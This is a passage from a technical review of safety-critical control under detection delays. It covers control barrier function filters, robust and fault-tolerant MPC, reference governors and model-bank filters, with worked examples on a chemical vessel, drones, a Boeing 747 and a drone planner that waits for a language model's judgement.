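Malik's system periodically renews its controller, which takes up to L seconds. Every Δt seconds, it checks how much time is left before it could reach the edge, and it starts a renewal when that time is L + 2Δt or less. Since the previous check found more than L + 2Δt, more than L + Δt is left when the renewal starts and more than Δt when it ends. If a check finds Δt or less, the fallback controller takes over immediately. The previous check found more than Δt left, so the system cannot have reached the edge between the two checks. Malik requires engineers to prove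 in advance that the fallback can handle every state in which it may take over.

In Malik's example, a car follows another, and h is the gap between them minus 5.55 m. The 5.55 m consists of a minimum gap of 3 m, 0.5 m for measurement error and 2.05 m for reacting and braking at a closing speed of 4 m/s. Malik assumes that the closing speed never exceeds √(16 + 16h) m/s, which gives

remaining time = (√(1 + h) − 1)/2

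With L = 50 ms and Δt = 20 ms, a renewal starts when 90 ms are left, at h = 0.39 m, and the fallback takes over when 20 ms are left, at h = 0.08 m.

In the simulations, two schedulers that waited for the gap to reach a fixed distance acted too late and broke the safety limit. Two others kept the cars safe. One used a formula for the remaining time, which took 2 microseconds per check. The other simulated the cars' future motion, which took 121 microseconds per check.

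The formula relies on the closing speed staying within an assumed limit. At h = 3 m, the limit is 8 m/s and the remaining time is 0.5 s. If the car is closing at that limit, its closing speed must drop at 8 m/s² to stay within it. The car can brake at only 6 m/s², and if the car in front brakes just as hard, the closing speed does not drop at all. Then h reaches zero after 0.375 s, even though the car is braking fully. The example excludes this case by assuming that the controller always keeps the closing speed within the limit.

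### From seconds back to distance

An engineer can also use the same integral to find the reserve for a known delay T, by solving for the value of h at which the remaining time equals T. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (Malik, 2026) does this for two robots, each with a top speed of 1 m/s, that must stay at least 1 m apart for the next 0.35 s. They can approach each other at no more than 2 m/s, so they need another 0.7 m, and the filter keeps them 1.7 m apart. The paper's theorem assumes smooth functions α that are zero at the edge, and for these the integral is infinite and gives no reserve. The robot example is sound because it uses a constant speed limit instead.

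Malik calculates the fastest fall over all commands the motors can carry out. The reserve therefore covers wrong commands as well as late ones, including those from a half-trained controller or an attacker like the one Garg and colleagues consider. If nothing else has changed, the robots stay 1 m apart for 0.35 s whatever the commands.

The safety margin covers a change in the dynamics only if h still can't fall faster than α after the change. Suppose one robot rolls down a slope at 2 m/s. The robots can then approach each other at 3 m/s and close 1.05 m of the gap in 0.35 s, leaving them only 0.65 m apart. To reserve room for an undetected mismatch, an engineer has to calculate α for the worst of the changed systems and keep the remaining time at T or more throughout normal operation. Malik's countdown can't replace this reserve because it needs a known start time, which is available for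 a computation but not for a mismatch.

### A delay that the model can predict across

Some delays need no reserve, such as when every command takes effect exactly τ seconds after the controller issues it. The filter has a record of the commands from the last τ seconds, so it can use the model to predict the state in which the next command will take effect. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* that a filter keeps the system safe if it applies the barrier condition to this predicted state instead of the current one. The predicted state responds to each new command without delay, so the ordinary safety proof applies, except during the first τ seconds, when the system follows commands that the filter did not choose. The proof has to assume that these commands are safe.

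Kiss, Daş and colleagues (*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, 2026) simulated a car that responds to commands after a 1.2 s delay as it approaches a slower car. A filter that ignored the delay broke the limits on both distance and braking. When the filter used prediction to account for the delay, the car's speed followed the same course as it would have with no delay.

The prediction has to be right, however. When Kiss and colleagues gave the filter a delay of 0.6 s instead of 1.2 s, the car came too close again. An additional safety term, which grows stronger near the edge of the safe set, prevented this. In a similar simulation with a delay of 1 s, Molnar and colleagues predicted that the car in front would keep its speed. The filter worked until that car braked at 2 m/s², and then safety failed. They solved this by assuming that the car in front might brake at up to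 a = 2.5 m/s². Over the delay, its position may then differ from the prediction by

½aτ² = 1.25 m

and its speed by 2.5 m/s. The filter has to allow for both, so an unpredicted change brings back a reserve of the same form as the drone's drift, ½dT².

A model mismatch makes each prediction wrong in the same way. If the drone's commands take effect after 0.5 s and the model leaves out a wind that accelerates the drone toward the wall at 2 m/s², the predicted position is off by 25 cm and the predicted speed by 1 m/s. These errors do not accumulate across predictions, because the filter starts each one from a new measurement. But they are always in the direction of the wall, and the filter cannot correct them until it has a better model.

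A fallback controller with a correct model of the new wind can predict where the drone will be when its first command takes effect and choose that command accordingly, but even it cannot recover the safety margin lost by then.

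## How does a planner keep a way out while detection is under way?

A safety filter checks one command at a time, whereas a planner can slow down or change route well before it runs out of room. Planners usually use model predictive control (MPC). At each time step, the controller uses the dynamics model to find the best sequence of N commands that keeps the system within all limits and leaves it in an invariant set. It applies only the first command, measures the new state and plans again.

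The plan usually leaves out disturbances, so the real state drifts away from it. Constraint tightening allows for this by planning against stricter limits than the real ones. Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues (2022), in *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening*, describe the standard version for linear systems. A feedback law corrects part of each deviation e from the plan, so the deviation follows

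e(i+1) = (A + BK) e(i) + w(i)

where A and B describe the system, K is the strength of the feedback and w is a disturbance within known bounds. The largest deviation possible after i steps gives the amount of tightening for that step. Engineers can calculate it before the system runs, because it does not depend on the plan.

A detection delay needs a different calculation because the size of the deviation depends on the plan once the dynamics have changed. The system must also remain recoverable throughout the delay.

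### A vessel that loses its cooling

Suppose a chemical vessel is x degrees above its normal temperature, and x must not exceed 10. From one minute to the next, the temperature follows

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) + w(k) while the main cooling works

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k) after it fails

Here u is the effect of a small backup unit that can heat or cool the vessel by up to 1.2 degrees a minute, and w is a disturbance of up to 0.2 degrees. The controller lowers u by 0.4 for each degree the vessel's temperature is above the plan.

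While the cooling works, the deviation follows e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + w(k). It is at most 0.2 degrees after one minute and 0.3 after two, and it never exceeds 0.4. With ordinary tightening, the planner may therefore hold the vessel at up to 9.6 degrees.

After the failure, the backup unit at full cooling can keep x at 5 at best, since 1.2 × 5 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 5. Above that, the worst disturbance makes the temperature climb out of control, so the recoverable set is x ≤ 5. If the plan holds the vessel at s degrees, u is 0.1s when there is no deviation. After the failure, the old controller then produces

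e(k+1) = 0.8e(k) + 0.3s + w(k)

The ordinary calculation omits the term 0.3s. Because of this term, the failure heats the vessel faster when the plan is hotter. With an initial deviation of 0.4, the planner must keep s + e at 5 or less for the whole delay.

| Longest total delay | Highest temperature the planner may hold |
|---|---|
| Failure not considered | 9.6 degrees |
| None | 4.6 degrees |
| 1 minute | 3.44 degrees |
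| 3 minutes | 2.48 degrees |
| 6 minutes | 1.97 degrees |

If the planned temperature varies, the planner must repeat the check from every step of the plan, because the cooling may fail at any of them. It must also use only commands it has checked. An ordinary MPC controller replans every minute with the old model, and it might respond to the rising temperature with a new plan that starts from the higher temperature. The planner can either commit to its checked commands for the whole detection delay or check every command that a new plan might contain.

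Tightening constraints for ordinary disturbances may not cover the detection delay, even in a system with fault detectors. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (Riverso, Boem and colleagues, 2014) describes a network of machines that each have an MPC controller and a detector. After an alarm, the network disconnects the faulty machine. Each controller treats its neighbours' influence as a bounded disturbance and calculates the bound by assuming that they stay within their own limits. A faulty neighbour may break those limits before the alarm, and its influence may then exceed the bound.

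### Choosing targets for a whole interval

*Reference Governor-Based Fault-Tolerant Constrained Control* plans with the changed dynamics. A reference governor is an add-on to an existing controller that changes the controller's targets, such as an aircraft's roll angle, when the requested targets would break a limit. This version chooses all targets for the next T_d steps at once and keeps to them, so it can't respond to new requests until those steps are over.

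A bank of Kalman filters runs alongside, one for the healthy system and one for each fault on a list. At the end of the interval, the detector selects the operating mode that best explains the measurements. The sequence of targets has to satisfy these conditions:

- If the system stays healthy, it remains within its normal limits.
- If any listed fault is present from the start of the interval, the system stays within a set of relaxed limits under the old controller.
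- With that fault, the state after T_d steps lies in a recoverable set, from which the new controller can return the system to its normal limits within T_r steps.

The relaxed limits may apply for at most T_e steps. They are acceptable only if the normal limits are stricter than safety requires, for example to extend the life of the equipment. If the normal limit is a wall, it cannot be relaxed, so the engineer must use the wall as the relaxed limit and move the normal limit inward. The gap between the two is the reserved margin. For the vessel, raising the limit above 10 degrees would not enlarge the recoverable set, because the backup unit cannot reliably cool the vessel from above 5 degrees.

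A fault late in the interval may leave too few faulty measurements for the detector to recognise it. The detector then finds it at the end of the next interval, up to 2T_d steps after it began. The recovery must fit into the remaining time, so the paper requires

T_r < T_e − 2T_d

The next sequence of targets starts from a new measurement, so the governor again checks that each fault would leave the system recoverable. But a fault may already have pushed the system so far that no sequence passes. In that case the governor keeps the last target and, according to the paper, the detector should find the fault in fewer than T_d further steps. Without a passing check, nothing guarantees that the system will still be recoverable by then. The governor also tests only faults that begin at the start of the interval. A fault that begins later produces a different path, so a strict guarantee would require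 checking every possible starting step.

The paper simulates a Boeing 747 that loses its vertical stabilizer, the upright tail fin. The fallback steers with unequal engine thrust. Normally, roll must stay within 5 degrees and sideslip within 2 degrees, each with a probability of at least 95% at every step. The relaxed limits are 6 and 3 degrees with the same probability, and they may last 25 steps of 0.2 s. With T_d = 6, a late fault leaves 25 − 12 = 13 steps for the recovery. The simulation uses T_r = 13, which is one step too long for the strict inequality, but the aircraft still returned to its targets and normal limits in 100 simulated failures. The 95% applies to each step separately, so the aircraft may exceed the relaxed limits at some point during a 25-step recovery even if everything works as designed.

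### Inputs that reveal a fault

The governor also chooses targets that make the modes easier to tell apart. For two modes with prior probabilities P₁ and P₂, the chance of choosing the wrong one is at most

√(P₁P₂) · e^(−ρ)

where ρ grows with the square of the difference between the measurements predicted for the two modes. Suppose both modes are equally likely and equally noisy, and ρ is 1. The bound is then 18%. Targets that double the difference raise ρ to 4 and reduce the bound to 0.9%.

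A weight Ω between 0 and 1 sets the governor's trade-off between following the requested targets and reducing this bound. Once the aircraft reaches its target, the governor can keep varying the command slightly so that a fault will still show. The resulting optimization is generally not convex, so a solver may miss the best sequence.

In 1,000 simulations of the Boeing, when the governor took detection into account, the detector identified the lost stabilizer every time and recognised a healthy aircraft in about 98% of cases. Without the detection term, the detector was right in only 58.1% of cases for one of the two modes. (This figure is for the faulty mode in the paper's text, but for the healthy mode in its table.) Including detection reduced the score for following the requested targets by 34.4%.

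An input that reveals a fault can also bring the system closer to danger. In the vessel, the cooling failure adds 0.3x to the next temperature. Even with an exact thermometer, disturbances can hide a difference of up to 0.4 degrees, so a single reading is certain to reveal the failure only if x is above 1.33. The vessel might run near its normal temperature for a long time without showing any sign that the cooling has failed. To test the cooling, the controller has to heat the vessel, which uses up part of the margin.

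The real temperature may be 0.4 degrees below the plan, so the planned temperature must be at least 1.74 degrees to be sure of detection within one reading. If the fallback takes another two minutes to act, the total delay is three minutes, and the planned temperature must not exceed 2.48 degrees if recovery is to be guaranteed. Any planned temperature between these limits meets both requirements. With a total delay of 11 minutes or more, the upper limit falls below the lower one, and the planner has to give up either guaranteed detection within one reading or guaranteed recovery.

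The cart with the slipping wheel has a similar conflict. With a 2 cm sensor error, detecting a 10% loss requires more than 80 cm of commanded movement in one direction. Driving faster shortens the time this takes but not the distance. A cart 50 cm from the end of its rail can't complete the test going forward, but it can by backing away. A planner should look for such harmless tests first, although some faults show only in a risky maneuver, such as hard braking.

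Harirchi and Ozay leave how to choose inputs that reveal a fault to future work. A planner that commits to such inputs could rely on a shorter delay than the one T-detectability guarantees for all inputs, if it proves the shorter limit. The governor reduces the bound on misidentification but does not guarantee a correct result after T_d steps. Its authors suggest waiting until two consecutive intervals give the same result. For a late fault in the Boeing example, this could raise the delay to 18 steps and leave only 7 for the recovery.

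### A fallback plan for a failed camera

Robots that rely on cameras have a related problem in rain or darkness, when a neural network may misestimate the robot's state even though the dynamics are unchanged. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023), the planner calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan at every step. The fallback plan uses only the sensors that still work. It must reach a recovery set, such as landing in a field, for all disturbances and for all estimation errors within a stated bound.

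Both plans begin with the same command, so the robot can carry it out and then continue with either plan. If an alarm is raised at the next step, the fallback is still available. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down and kept a landing area on the near side within reach until it had found a safe path to one on the far side. With a planner that calculated its fallback only after the camera had failed, the drone crashed onto the road.

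This arrangement reserves no time for detection. The proof requires every estimate before the alarm to be within the error bound, so the alarm has to come no later than the first bad estimate. To limit the chance of a late alarm, the researchers record runs in which the estimate fails and note an anomaly score at the first failure in each run. They then set the alarm threshold so that only about a fraction δ of these scores fall below it. If new runs come from the same conditions as the n recorded failures, the probability of missing the first bad estimate is at most

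δ + 1/(n + 1)

A limit of 5% therefore requires at least 20 recorded failures. If conditions change, the bound gets worse by an amount the researchers cannot calculate without further assumptions.

They tested the method on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 m of the centre line while taxiing along a runway. The network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the test runs included rain, snow and night. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After calibration on 100 runs, the rate of missed failures in 900 test runs stayed within the bound at every setting. False alarms were close to zero for risk limits as low as 5%. With a risk limit of 10%, no run broke a safety limit, and more than 80% of the runs in which the aircraft braked would otherwise have ended in failure. These results support the probability bound for alarms at the first bad estimate, but the runs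 did not test what happens when an alarm comes later.

### Waiting for a language model

Some decisions take much longer than one time step. If a delivery drone finds an unusual object on its landing pad, a language model may need several seconds to decide whether the object is dangerous and where else to land. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that reserves safety margin for this delay.

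A fast detector first compares the scene with scenes from normal flights, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. If the scene is too unfamiliar, the detector raises an alarm and the language model starts to reason. The planner keeps a plan for each of several recovery regions. If the model needs at most K steps, the plans must contain identical commands for that time:

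uⁱ(t), …, uⁱ(t+K) = uʲ(t), …, uʲ(t+K) for all recovery plans i and j

After the alarm, the drone follows these shared commands, and it can still reach every region on the list when the answer arrives. The constraint does not set a speed limit, but the drone usually slows down because at high speed it would soon be unable to reach some of the regions. If the model classifies the object as harmless, the drone resumes its flight.

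The researchers compared three planners in 500 simulated flights with K = 1.5 s. In every flight, AESOP reached the region the language model chose. This follows from the design, because the simulated answer never took longer than K. A planner that maintained recovery plans but kept flying its normal route during the wait succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that planned a recovery only after the answer succeeded in 15%. These low rates show how often the wait alone can make a recovery plan useless. A drone can move 2.25 m along an axis during the wait at the simulation's speed limit of 1.5 m/s per axis.

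Success here means reaching the chosen region, even if the choice was wrong. In a separate test on text descriptions of unusual scenes, GPT-4 decided correctly in 90% of cases whether an air taxi needed to change its plan, and it recognised 89% of the hazards. The theorem guarantees only that at least one recovery region stays within reach during normal flight, so the model may sometimes have only one region to choose.

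The reserved time starts at the fast detector's alarm and covers only the language model's reasoning. If the detector reacts late, the drone may already have lost the option it needs. The proof also assumes that the drone follows its dynamics model exactly. To cover a change in the wind as well, the planner would have to calculate the shared stretch with the changed dynamics, as the reference governor does.

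For flights with a real drone, the researchers sent 500 test queries to GPT-3.5. The answers took 3.1 s on average, and the researchers set K to 4.3 s, which covered 95% of them. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 18.9 s on average, longer than the planner's 10 s horizon.

Long waits remain a problem for newer systems. *VLCP* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to rewrite a robot arm's control program, has a median wait of 18.8 s per revision. A drone moving at 1 m/s would travel almost 19 m in that time.

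Other recent designs shorten the wait or work around it. *TacitVLA* (2026) trains a robot controller on written reasoning but doesn't have it write any during operation, which makes it up to 3.4 times faster than a version that does. *RAD-LAD* (2026) always produces a driving plan in a single pass through its network and adds reasoning only if there is time. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a planner updates a robot's path 5 to 20 times a second, while advice from a vision-language model arrives 1 to 2 s late and counts for less as it ages.

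Having a plan at every moment removes the wait, but a safety proof still has to show that the plan leads to a recoverable state. AESOP's shared commands are meant to keep the recommended route open while the robot waits for an answer. Giving old advice less weight does not do this, though it reduces the harm from an outdated answer.

### When the answer comes too late

Suppose the vessel's planner allows for a delay of 3 minutes and holds 2.48 degrees, but the fallback takes over after 4 minutes. In the worst case, the vessel is then at 5.43 degrees, which is below the limit of 10 but outside the recoverable set. Even with full backup cooling, it may pass 10 degrees about 14 minutes later.

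With the reference governor, a detection that takes longer than 2T_d leaves too little time for the planned recovery. The system may then exceed its normal limits for longer than T_e, and it may become unrecoverable. The planner for failed cameras has no time margin for late detection. After a single undetected bad estimate, its fallback plan may start from the wrong position, and the guarantee no longer applies to that run. The probability bound already counts such a run as a miss.

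AESOP's proof covers only answers that arrive within K steps. With the K the researchers chose, about one in 20 answers to the test queries would have come too late. None did during the flights, but there were only a few flights. The researchers leave what to do after a timeout to future work.

Their proof suggests a partial solution. Every recovery plan on the list is still feasible after K steps, so the drone could follow a default plan if no answer has arrived by then. It would still obey all limits in the planner's model and reach one of the recovery regions. But without the language model's judgement, it might land in the area that is on fire. A region where the drone can hover is a better default, as long as the hazard is on the ground and the battery lasts. If the drone can still reach the other regions from there, it can still use a late answer.

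## Can a controller stay safe without knowing the delay?

A timed reserve protects the system only if the alarm comes within the time allowed. A controller can avoid this dependence by using, before any alarm, only commands that are safe under both the old and the changed dynamics.

After its cooling fails, the chemical vessel from the planning example is recoverable up to 5 degrees above its normal temperature. Suppose a safety filter allows a command u at temperature x only if

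1.2x + u + 0.2 ≤ 5

The left side is the highest temperature the vessel could reach a minute later if the main cooling had already failed. At 3 degrees, the filter allows any command the backup unit can carry out. At 4 degrees it forbids heating, and at 5 degrees it requires full cooling. Any command that passes is also safe while the main cooling works, because the vessel then ends up cooler. The vessel therefore never exceeds 5 degrees, however long the failure goes unnoticed.

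The planner's own commands all pass this check if the planner holds the vessel at 3.44 degrees or less, whatever the delay. The timed reserve also allowed 3.44 degrees for a one-minute delay, but only 1.97 degrees for a six-minute delay, because it assumed that the old controller would continue unchecked until the fallback took over. The filter instead checks each new command against the latest measured temperature.

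### Working backwards from the fault

Yang and Ozay turn this idea into a general method for systems with finitely many states and actions. Each fault they list has its own requirement, which may be weaker than the healthy system's.

If the controller learned of every fault at once, it would be enough to keep the healthy system in states from which the faulty one can still meet its requirement. With a delay, this is not enough. The controller predicts the effect of each action with the healthy dynamics while the system follows the faulty ones, so the system may break a requirement or reach a state with no way out. To prevent this, the method restricts the actions as well:

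1. Find all states from which some strategy meets the requirement of the faulty system.
2. Among these, find the largest set C in which the faulty system can remain forever. For each state in C, list the actions that are certain to keep the faulty system in C.
3. Find a strategy that meets the requirement of the healthy system while staying in C and using only the listed actions.

When the fault occurs, the system is in C because the strategy has kept it there. The controller, still unaware of the fault, takes a listed action, so the next state is also in C. The same holds for every later step until the controller learns of the fault.

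This argument doesn't depend on how many steps detection takes, so it holds for any bound on the delay. Avoiding forbidden states requires no bound at all. Yang and Ozay require a finite delay because their systems must also eventually reach goals, and a faulty system may not reach its goal until the controller switches to the strategy made for it.

The method also saves computation. In general, a controller with incomplete information must track every set of states the system might be in, and the number of such sets grows exponentially. Yang and Ozay avoid this by considering only requirements that a run is sure to meet if it begins in a permitted way and the rest of the run would meet the requirement on its own. A later thesis, *Correct-By-Construction Fault-Tolerant Control*, develops the approach further and applies its synthesis methods to the thermal management of a fuel cell.

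### The five-state example

In Yang and Ozay's toy system, before the fault, the controller must avoid q5, eventually stay within q3 and q4, and keep visiting both. After the fault, it must still avoid q5 and eventually stay within q3 and q4, but it no longer has to keep visiting both.

The first two steps of the method give C = {q2, q3, q4}. In q3 and q4, both actions keep the faulty system in C. In q2 only action b does, because a may lead to q1.

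| State | Actions allowed before the alarm | Good start if the alarm is immediate | Good start if the alarm is delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | none | no | no |
| q2 | b | yes | no |
| q3 | a, b | yes | yes |
| q4 | a, b | yes | yes |
| q5 | none | no | no |

The healthy system needs action a in q2, so the third step removes that state. A one-step delay is enough to cause this loss, and longer delays remove no further states.

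### A second fault before the first alarm

The proof assumes that the engineer knows how the system behaves after each fault, that faults are permanent, and that the controller always knows the current state. It also assumes that only one fault can come next and that no further fault occurs before the controller learns of the first. If the controller only has to avoid forbidden states, several faults may be possible next, as long as it uses only actions that are safe under all of them.

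Suppose that the vessel's backup unit may lose half its power after the main cooling fails. With both faults, the vessel is recoverable only up to 2 degrees, since 1.2 × 2 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 2. Yang and Ozay's method starts from the worst fault and works backwards, so it would keep the vessel at 2 degrees or less from the beginning.

Before the first alarm, however, the controller checks commands only against the failure of the main cooling. At 2 degrees, that check requires 0.6 degrees of cooling. If the backup unit has already lost half its power, it delivers only 0.3 degrees, and the vessel may reach 2.3 degrees, where recovery is no longer certain. To cover two faults in quick succession, the engineer has to list the pair as another possible next fault.

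### Checking a bank of models

A controller that can rule out some of the possible dynamics needs to forbid fewer commands. In *Safety control of hidden mode hybrid systems*, Verma and Del Vecchio base control of a system whose current mode is hidden on an estimate of the modes it could be in. AL-Sunni and colleagues use recent prediction errors to decide which models their safety filter must take into account.

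Their filter holds a bank of candidate models, for example one for each combination of wind and payload on a grid. At every step, each model j predicts the new state from the previous measured state and command. Its score is the sum of its squared errors over the last W steps:

E_j = Σ ‖measured state − state predicted by model j‖²

The filter weights the variables so that those with different units count about equally. It keeps every model whose score is within a tolerance η of the best:

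E_j ≤ E_min + η

It then chooses the command closest to the original one that satisfies the barrier condition under every model it has kept. In the simplest case, the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state)

with α between 0 and 1. If a command takes several steps to affect h, the filter uses a longer chain of such conditions. With η = 0, it relies on the best-fitting model alone. With a large enough η, it enforces the condition for the whole bank and becomes an ordinary robust filter.

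According to the paper's theorem, the system stays safe if the following conditions hold at every step:

- The bank contains a model that, for every command, is no more optimistic about safety than the true dynamics are.
- The tolerance is large enough for the filter to keep that model.
- At least one command satisfies the barrier condition for all the models kept.
- When the filter uses a chain of conditions, a change in the dynamics does not itself break one of the intermediate conditions.

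The bank doesn't have to contain the true dynamics, but the controller can't determine which model is the cautious one or how large η must be to keep it. AL-Sunni and colleagues choose η by experiment. Only the setting that enforces the whole bank is certain to keep the cautious model.

### Old data just after a change

Immediately after a change, all the data in the window come from the old dynamics, so the model that has just become correct has a poor score. Suppose the vessel's filter uses a window of five readings and a bank of two models, one with working cooling and one with failed cooling. The planner is holding the vessel at 3 degrees when the cooling fails. Leaving out disturbances, the scores develop as follows:

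| Readings since the failure | Temperature | Score of the working-cooling model | Score of the failed-cooling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 4.05 |
| 1 | 3.90 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 4.62 | 2.18 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 4.10 | 1.62 |

A filter with η = 0 uses the wrong model for three commands. By the time it switches, the vessel is at 5.2 degrees and recovery is no longer certain. A filter that enforces both models increases the third command from 0.35 to 0.74 degrees of cooling, which brings the vessel to 4.8 degrees instead.

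A tolerance of 1 would also have worked, because the failed-cooling model comes within 1 of the best model after two readings. But to retain the failed-cooling model from the start of the failure, a filter needs a tolerance of 4.05, which in this bank means enforcing every model. The more a fault changes the system's behaviour, the worse its model fits data from before the fault, so the most severe faults need the largest tolerance.

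After W new readings, no old data remain in the window. This limits how long old data can distort the filter's ranking, but it doesn't guarantee that the cautious model will then rank near the top. Several models may fit the recent data equally well but imply different sets of safe commands.

The problem can last longer if a method discards models permanently. In *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults*, Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues (2025) start with a bounded range of possible dynamics and remove whatever the measurements contradict. Their planner keeps the system within its limits for every model that remains. If a fault then changes the dynamics to ones already removed, the planner protects against the wrong models until the data contradict all of them and the algorithm restores the original range.

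Daniels and colleagues simulated a mild fault for ten steps, during which the volume of the set of models shrank from 0.3 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ on average, and then a more severe fault. The method detected the second fault in all 120 runs, after 1.33 steps on average, and the system stayed within its limits. However, the system had started close to its target and far from those limits, so it had room to deviate before the fault was detected. Guaranteeing safety before detection would require either a reserved safety margin or a planner that never narrows the original range. If the data contradict even that range, they advise shutting the system down.

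### The simulated and real tests

AL-Sunni and colleagues simulated a quadrotor descending through five gates between obstacles. The gates left corridors 0.84 m wide, alternating between left and right. A sideways wind reversed without warning at three heights, and an unknown payload added 30% to the drone's mass. The bank held 11,341 models, none of which matched the true dynamics exactly, and the window covered five readings, or 0.1 s. Each filter flew from the same 26 random starting positions.

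| Filter | Hit no obstacle | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true dynamics | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model bank, best fit only (η = 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive, with a robustness margin that shrinks as it learns | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Adaptive, with a predictor-based force estimate | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Adaptive, with a disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Robust to the worst wind and drag | 100% | 0% | 0% |
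| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The robust filter avoided the obstacles only because it climbed out of the test area within 0.35 s and never came back. Its worst-case safety condition acted on total thrust, which gives almost no sideways control when the drone is level. That may be why it climbed, so its failure doesn't show that every robust filter would fail on this course.

The adaptive filters were also at a disadvantage because they estimated an extra force on the drone but, unlike the model bank, did not explicitly model how the payload weakened its response to commands. All their observed collisions happened after the filter found no command that met every condition and the software passed on the unfiltered one. Even with no failures in 26 flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

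The filter also succeeded from every start with tolerances of 0.01 and 0.05, at which it kept tens of models. Larger tolerances kept the drone farther from the obstacles. The median closest approach over the original course and random variations of it was 16.7 cm with a tolerance of 0, 21.0 cm with 0.01 and 26.7 cm with 0.05. On the 13 starts used to compare interventions, the filter also changed the commands less in total with the larger tolerances, perhaps because it made its corrections earlier.

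The paper reports no flights with the whole bank enforced, the only setting certain to keep the cautious model. With η = 0, the theorem may not apply during the first 0.1 s after each wind reversal. The drone probably survived these intervals because it had enough clearance, which served as an uncalculated reserve for the delay. Even an unexpected acceleration of 5 m/s² would move it only 2.5 cm in 0.1 s, although it would then have to lose the speed it had gained.

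The hardware tests all used η = 0 as well. For the small quadrotor beside the fan, the bank contained 250,000 combinations of sideways forces, and the window covered three readings. In another test, a weight swung from the drone on a rope, so the disturbance kept changing. The drone stayed safe while the weight was swinging and after the researchers cut the rope in flight. With a fixed model, it broke the safety limit before they could cut the rope.

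The researchers also used the model bank in the planner of a small race car. With the bank, the car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber tyres. With a fixed model, it left the track and crashed on both. These comparisons show that adapting worked better than keeping one outdated model, but they don't include a permanently robust controller or a timed reserve.

### What permanent robustness costs

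*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) uses three simulations to measure how much performance a robust filter gives up compared with an adaptive one, which learns the unknown parameters. In the first, a car had to stay at least 1.8 s behind another without knowing its own drag. On average, the robust filter kept it 6.27 m farther back than necessary, compared with 0.53 m for the adaptive filter. In the second, a robot going around an obstacle in an unknown drift took 8.40 s to arrive with the robust filter and 7.42 s with the adaptive one.

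In the third simulation, a drone had to fly through a 0.4 m gap in an unknown wind. The robust filter stopped it before the gap because the margins around the two obstacles overlapped. If the drone hovered in the middle, the filter would require a push of at least 1.04 N away from each obstacle, and no command can do both. The drone had enough thrust, since it could push with 10 N and the filter assumed at most 3 N of wind. The filter blocked the gap because its settings made it intervene so early.

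A timed reserve might have let the drone through the gap. The drone had a mass of 1 kg, so the strongest wind would accelerate it at 3 m/s² and its own thrust could accelerate it at 10 m/s². By the formula for a hovering drone, the 0.2 m of clearance on each side is enough for a total delay of 0.3 s if the drone enters the gap with no sideways speed.

Kamaldar's simulations keep the unknown parameters constant, so they don't show how the controller performs while it learns about a sudden change in the wind. The adaptive filter does have some built-in protection, because it moves its estimate toward the most dangerous value as the system nears the edge of the safe set, and does so faster the closer the system gets. This could keep the system safe even after a jump in the wind, but only if the filter can update quickly enough and the motors are strong enough to carry out the resulting commands.

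For the drone by the wall, permanent robustness requires much less distance than a timed reserve. Suppose the drone approaches at 1 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², while wind may push it toward the wall at 2 m/s². It needs 0.25 m to stop in the wind and 0.125 m in still air. A filter that always assumes the wind could be blowing starts to brake at 0.25 m, without waiting for an alarm. If the motors respond 0.1 s late, it needs 0.47 m. A timed reserve for a total delay of 0.5 s needs 1.75 m. The robust filter needs so little distance here because braking is the right command with or without the wind.

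If the fault reverses the effect of a command, the comparison comes out the other way. Suppose a different vessel has no cooling of its own, and its backup unit starts to heat when the controller tells it to cool:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k) before the fault

x(k+1) = x(k) − u(k) + w(k) after the fault

The disturbance w is again at most 0.2 degrees. At the upper edge of any temperature range, u must be −0.2 or lower to keep the healthy vessel inside and 0.2 or higher to keep the faulty one inside, so no command is safe for both. A timed reserve still works. If the controller normally corrects half of each deviation, the healthy vessel stays within 0.4 degrees of its target. After the fault, the deviation can grow to 0.8, 1.4 and 2.3 degrees after one, two and three minutes. If the total delay is at most three minutes, 2.3 degrees of room is enough, because the fallback can then reverse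 the commands.

Permanent robustness also becomes more conservative as the list of faults grows. Control engineers use the term "passive fault-tolerant control" for a fixed controller that handles every listed fault without detecting any of them. *Development of a General Momentum Exchange Devices Fault Model* (2019), which covers the devices that turn spacecraft, explains that such a controller is more conservative than one that switches after detecting a fault, because engineers must choose it from the solutions that work in every case. A timed reserve has to cover only the worst drift that any single listed fault can cause, because the fallback can respond to the actual fault. This holds only if the delay includes the time needed to identify the fault.

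A single controller can sometimes handle a wide range of faults. *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) describes one that keeps the same settings whether one, two or three of the four rotors have failed. The paper recommends passive control as a "Plan B" for when information about the fault is late or wrong.

Engineers can also combine the two approaches by reserving safety margin only for the time until the alarm. From then until the detector identifies the fault, the fallback uses commands that are safe under every fault still possible. In the air-conditioning example, the stuck water pump took up to 80 minutes to detect and 160 to identify, so the margin would have to cover 80 minutes plus the reaction time. The healthy system could still use its full range of commands, as long as the margin kept it in states from which the fallback commands could keep it safe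 after the alarm.

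## Are learned controllers protected before the alarm?

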